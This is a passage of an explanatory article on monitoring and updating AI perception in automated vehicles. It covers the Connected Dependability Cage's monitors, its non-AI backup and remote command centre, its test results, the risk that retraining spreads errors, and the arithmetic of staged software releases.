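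Gava also recommends that analysts consider using video from roadside cameras, because a vehicle may fail to detect its own near miss, and that developers avoid sensors that output only the conclusions of a built-in AI, since the raw data might be needed to find out what went wrong.

### From an alarm to an update

Suppose a mattress is in a car's lane. The perception network doesn't detect it, but the monitor finds laser points that belong to no detected object. In Kaakai and Raffi's proposed design, a separate controller combines the AI's output with the monitor's result to produce the final command, which in this case would be to brake.

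The car then saves the preceding seconds of data from its buffer, along with the object list, the monitor's output and the software version. Hussain and colleagues require the software version for every recorded event. Without it, engineers could spend a week investigating a fault already fixed in the latest release.

Engineers replay the clip off-board to find the cause. The training data may have contained no mattresses, in which case more training images would help. Or the network may have detected the mattress and the tracking software discarded it as noise, in which case a code change would help. They also search the fleet's recordings for similar objects to find out whether the failure is common and whether it affects only mattresses.

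Engineers have to test a correction before releasing it. Gava wants the supplier to reproduce the conditions that triggered the dangerous behaviour and show that the vehicle now handles them safely. The scene also goes into a catalogue of test scenarios for later updates. Engineers should rerun the old scenarios too, because a network that has learned to detect mattresses may have become worse at detecting something else. *Support to Validation and Approval* (Douchain and Arbaretier, 2023) suggests a standard table that would link each type of correction to its risk of causing such a regression and to the skills it requires.

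Sometimes the monitor itself needs correcting. Suppose the fleet's laser check has raised 200 alarms, 50 for real obstacles and 150 for steam rising from the road. A higher threshold would remove 120 of the false alarms but also miss five of the obstacles. In the original break-even example, a dangerous failure did as much harm as 1,000 false alarms, and braking prevented the harm in 80% of cases. If all five obstacles were dangerous, missing them would do as much harm as 4,000 false alarms, far more than the 120 removed. Engineers would do better to add radar, which steam hardly affects.

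Off-board work can also improve a monitor without slowing it, as retraining did for the collision predictor FusionMonitor. Fraunhofer IKS's *Continuous Safety Assurance for AI-based Driving Functions* presents a similar loop of development, operation and learning, which includes monitoring the safety case's assumptions and analyzing root causes.

Robotaxi companies have published parts of such a design. According to Schubert and colleagues, Zoox has a "robot monitor" that assesses the health of the whole vehicle, detects faults and coordinates redundant systems, and Waymo's 2021 safety report describes comparable principles. Schubert and colleagues know of no public description of how such companies choose what to monitor. Waymo's recall reports, such as the one on school buses, describe more of the off-board work.

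### The Connected Dependability Cage

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a more fully documented example, built at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany. The system combines two on-board monitors, a backup perception system, a recorder and a remote command centre.

The main perception system consists of several different AI models, each of which produces its own list of objects. The Function Monitor compares the type, distance and size of the listed objects, but only within a safe zone around the car. The zone's size and shape depend on speed, steering angle and braking distance. Restricting the comparison to this zone avoids alarms about distant objects that one sensor detects and another cannot. If the lists differ by more than the limits taken from a hazard analysis, the car is supposed to exclude the model that disagrees with the majority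 and save the data.

The Anomaly Monitor uses methods such as autoencoders to look for scenes unlike those in the training data. When it finds one, the car is supposed to switch to a backup that does not use AI. The backup groups laser points and fits simple shapes to the groups, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. The car can then continue with restrictions or stop, while the recorder saves the scene for retraining.

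If the car cannot solve a problem itself, the command centre receives an alert. An operator can view the live camera and laser data, change the driving mode, order an emergency stop, drive the car remotely or send someone to it. Responsibility returns to the car only after the operator confirms that the problem is solved.

An earlier version, described in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024), used a model car in a laboratory. It compared one camera-based model with one laser-based model and required at least two kinds of sensor data to consistently show every object in the safety zone.

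For the 2026 tests, the team fitted a Volkswagen ID.3 with a box of sensors on its roof and drove it in a car park. To test the Function Monitor, they placed a box on the road with a picture of a car on it. The camera model classified the box as a truck, while the laser model did not recognise a vehicle. When the box entered the safe zone, the monitor detected the disagreement and the car made an emergency stop.

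The researchers tested the Anomaly Monitor by having a person lie down in the car's path. The training data included no one in that position, so the monitor raised an alarm, the car stopped and the recorder saved the scene. They then retrained the perception model with this recording and repeated the test. This time the model recognised the person as a pedestrian, and the monitor raised no alarm.

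These tests show that the parts can work together on a real car, including one complete pass from alarm to retraining, but they provide little evidence of how reliable the system is. Aslam and colleagues describe the evaluation as qualitative and give no rates of missed hazards or false alarms. With one success in one trial, we can be 95% confident only that the system succeeds more than 5% of the time.

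The poster test also used only two AI models, so a majority vote could not identify the wrong one. The car could only stop, and it might have braked for the supposed truck anyway if it had relied on its camera.

In the second test, the monitor did not trigger an emergency stop after retraining, which shows only that it now classified the scene as familiar. The person's safety then depended on the driving software, and the paper does not report how that software would have responded. The model may also have learned this particular scene without learning to recognise other people lying in other places.

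The team tested each monitor separately but not the switch to the backup. That switch could be difficult in this situation, because a person lying down does not look much like an upright cylinder. The team plans to test the full system's performance on public roads.

Such a system also depends on choosing which data to save. The project's sensors produce about 33.3 gigabytes per kilometre, so a 14-second clip at 15 metres per second would take up 7 gigabytes. The car can report the alarm immediately, but it may have to return to the depot before it can upload the full recording.

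### When the loop spreads an error

Retraining on recordings from the road can spread mistakes as well as corrections to every car. Suppose a reviewer mislabels the person lying on the road as a bag, and engineers use the recording to retrain the perception model and the Anomaly Monitor. The perception model would learn to classify the person as a bag, and the monitor would learn to treat the scene as normal. The monitor would have stopped the car before the update, but afterwards it would share the perception model's mistake.

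Companies can make this less likely by having a second person check the labels of safety-critical scenes, and by updating perception and its monitor at different times, so the old monitor can still raise an alarm if the new perception model fails. Engineers should also test the update on recordings they did not use for retraining.

The usual way to address the remaining risk is a staged release. Suppose an update goes to 38 cars for a week, then to 380 cars for two weeks, and then to the whole fleet of 3,800, with each car driving 50,000 miles a year. The table shows how many events a new fault would cause.

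| The fault causes one event per | First week, 38 cars | Next two weeks, 380 cars | Chance of at least one event before full release | Each week after full release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 miles | 37 | 731 | Almost 100% | 3,654 |
| 100,000 miles | 0.4 | 7 | Over 99.9% | 37 |
| 1 million miles | 0.04 | 0.7 | 54% | 3.7 |

The benefit is large for common faults. The company would notice the fault in the top row within a day or so and stop the release before the next stage, avoiding the 731 events there. But a fault that causes one event per million miles has almost an even chance of reaching the whole fleet unnoticed. Even if an event occurs, engineers may not connect it with the update, especially if the car doesn't detect its own mistake. The 38 cars also have to drive in varied conditions, because a summer trial cannot reveal a fault that appears only in snow.

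Staging an update that corrects a known danger leaves most cars exposed to that danger for longer. If the old software causes one event per million miles, about 10 more events happen during the three-week trial because most cars still run it. A company can reduce this number with a temporary restriction, as Waymo did when it kept its cars away from roads that might flood. It can also shorten the trial if the danger is severe and the correction is simple.

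The company must also be able to return to the previous version. That brings back the old fault, but engineers know what it is and can restrict the cars accordingly. During a staged release, two versions are on the road at once, so the York monitor for unapproved software needs a record of which version each car should be running.
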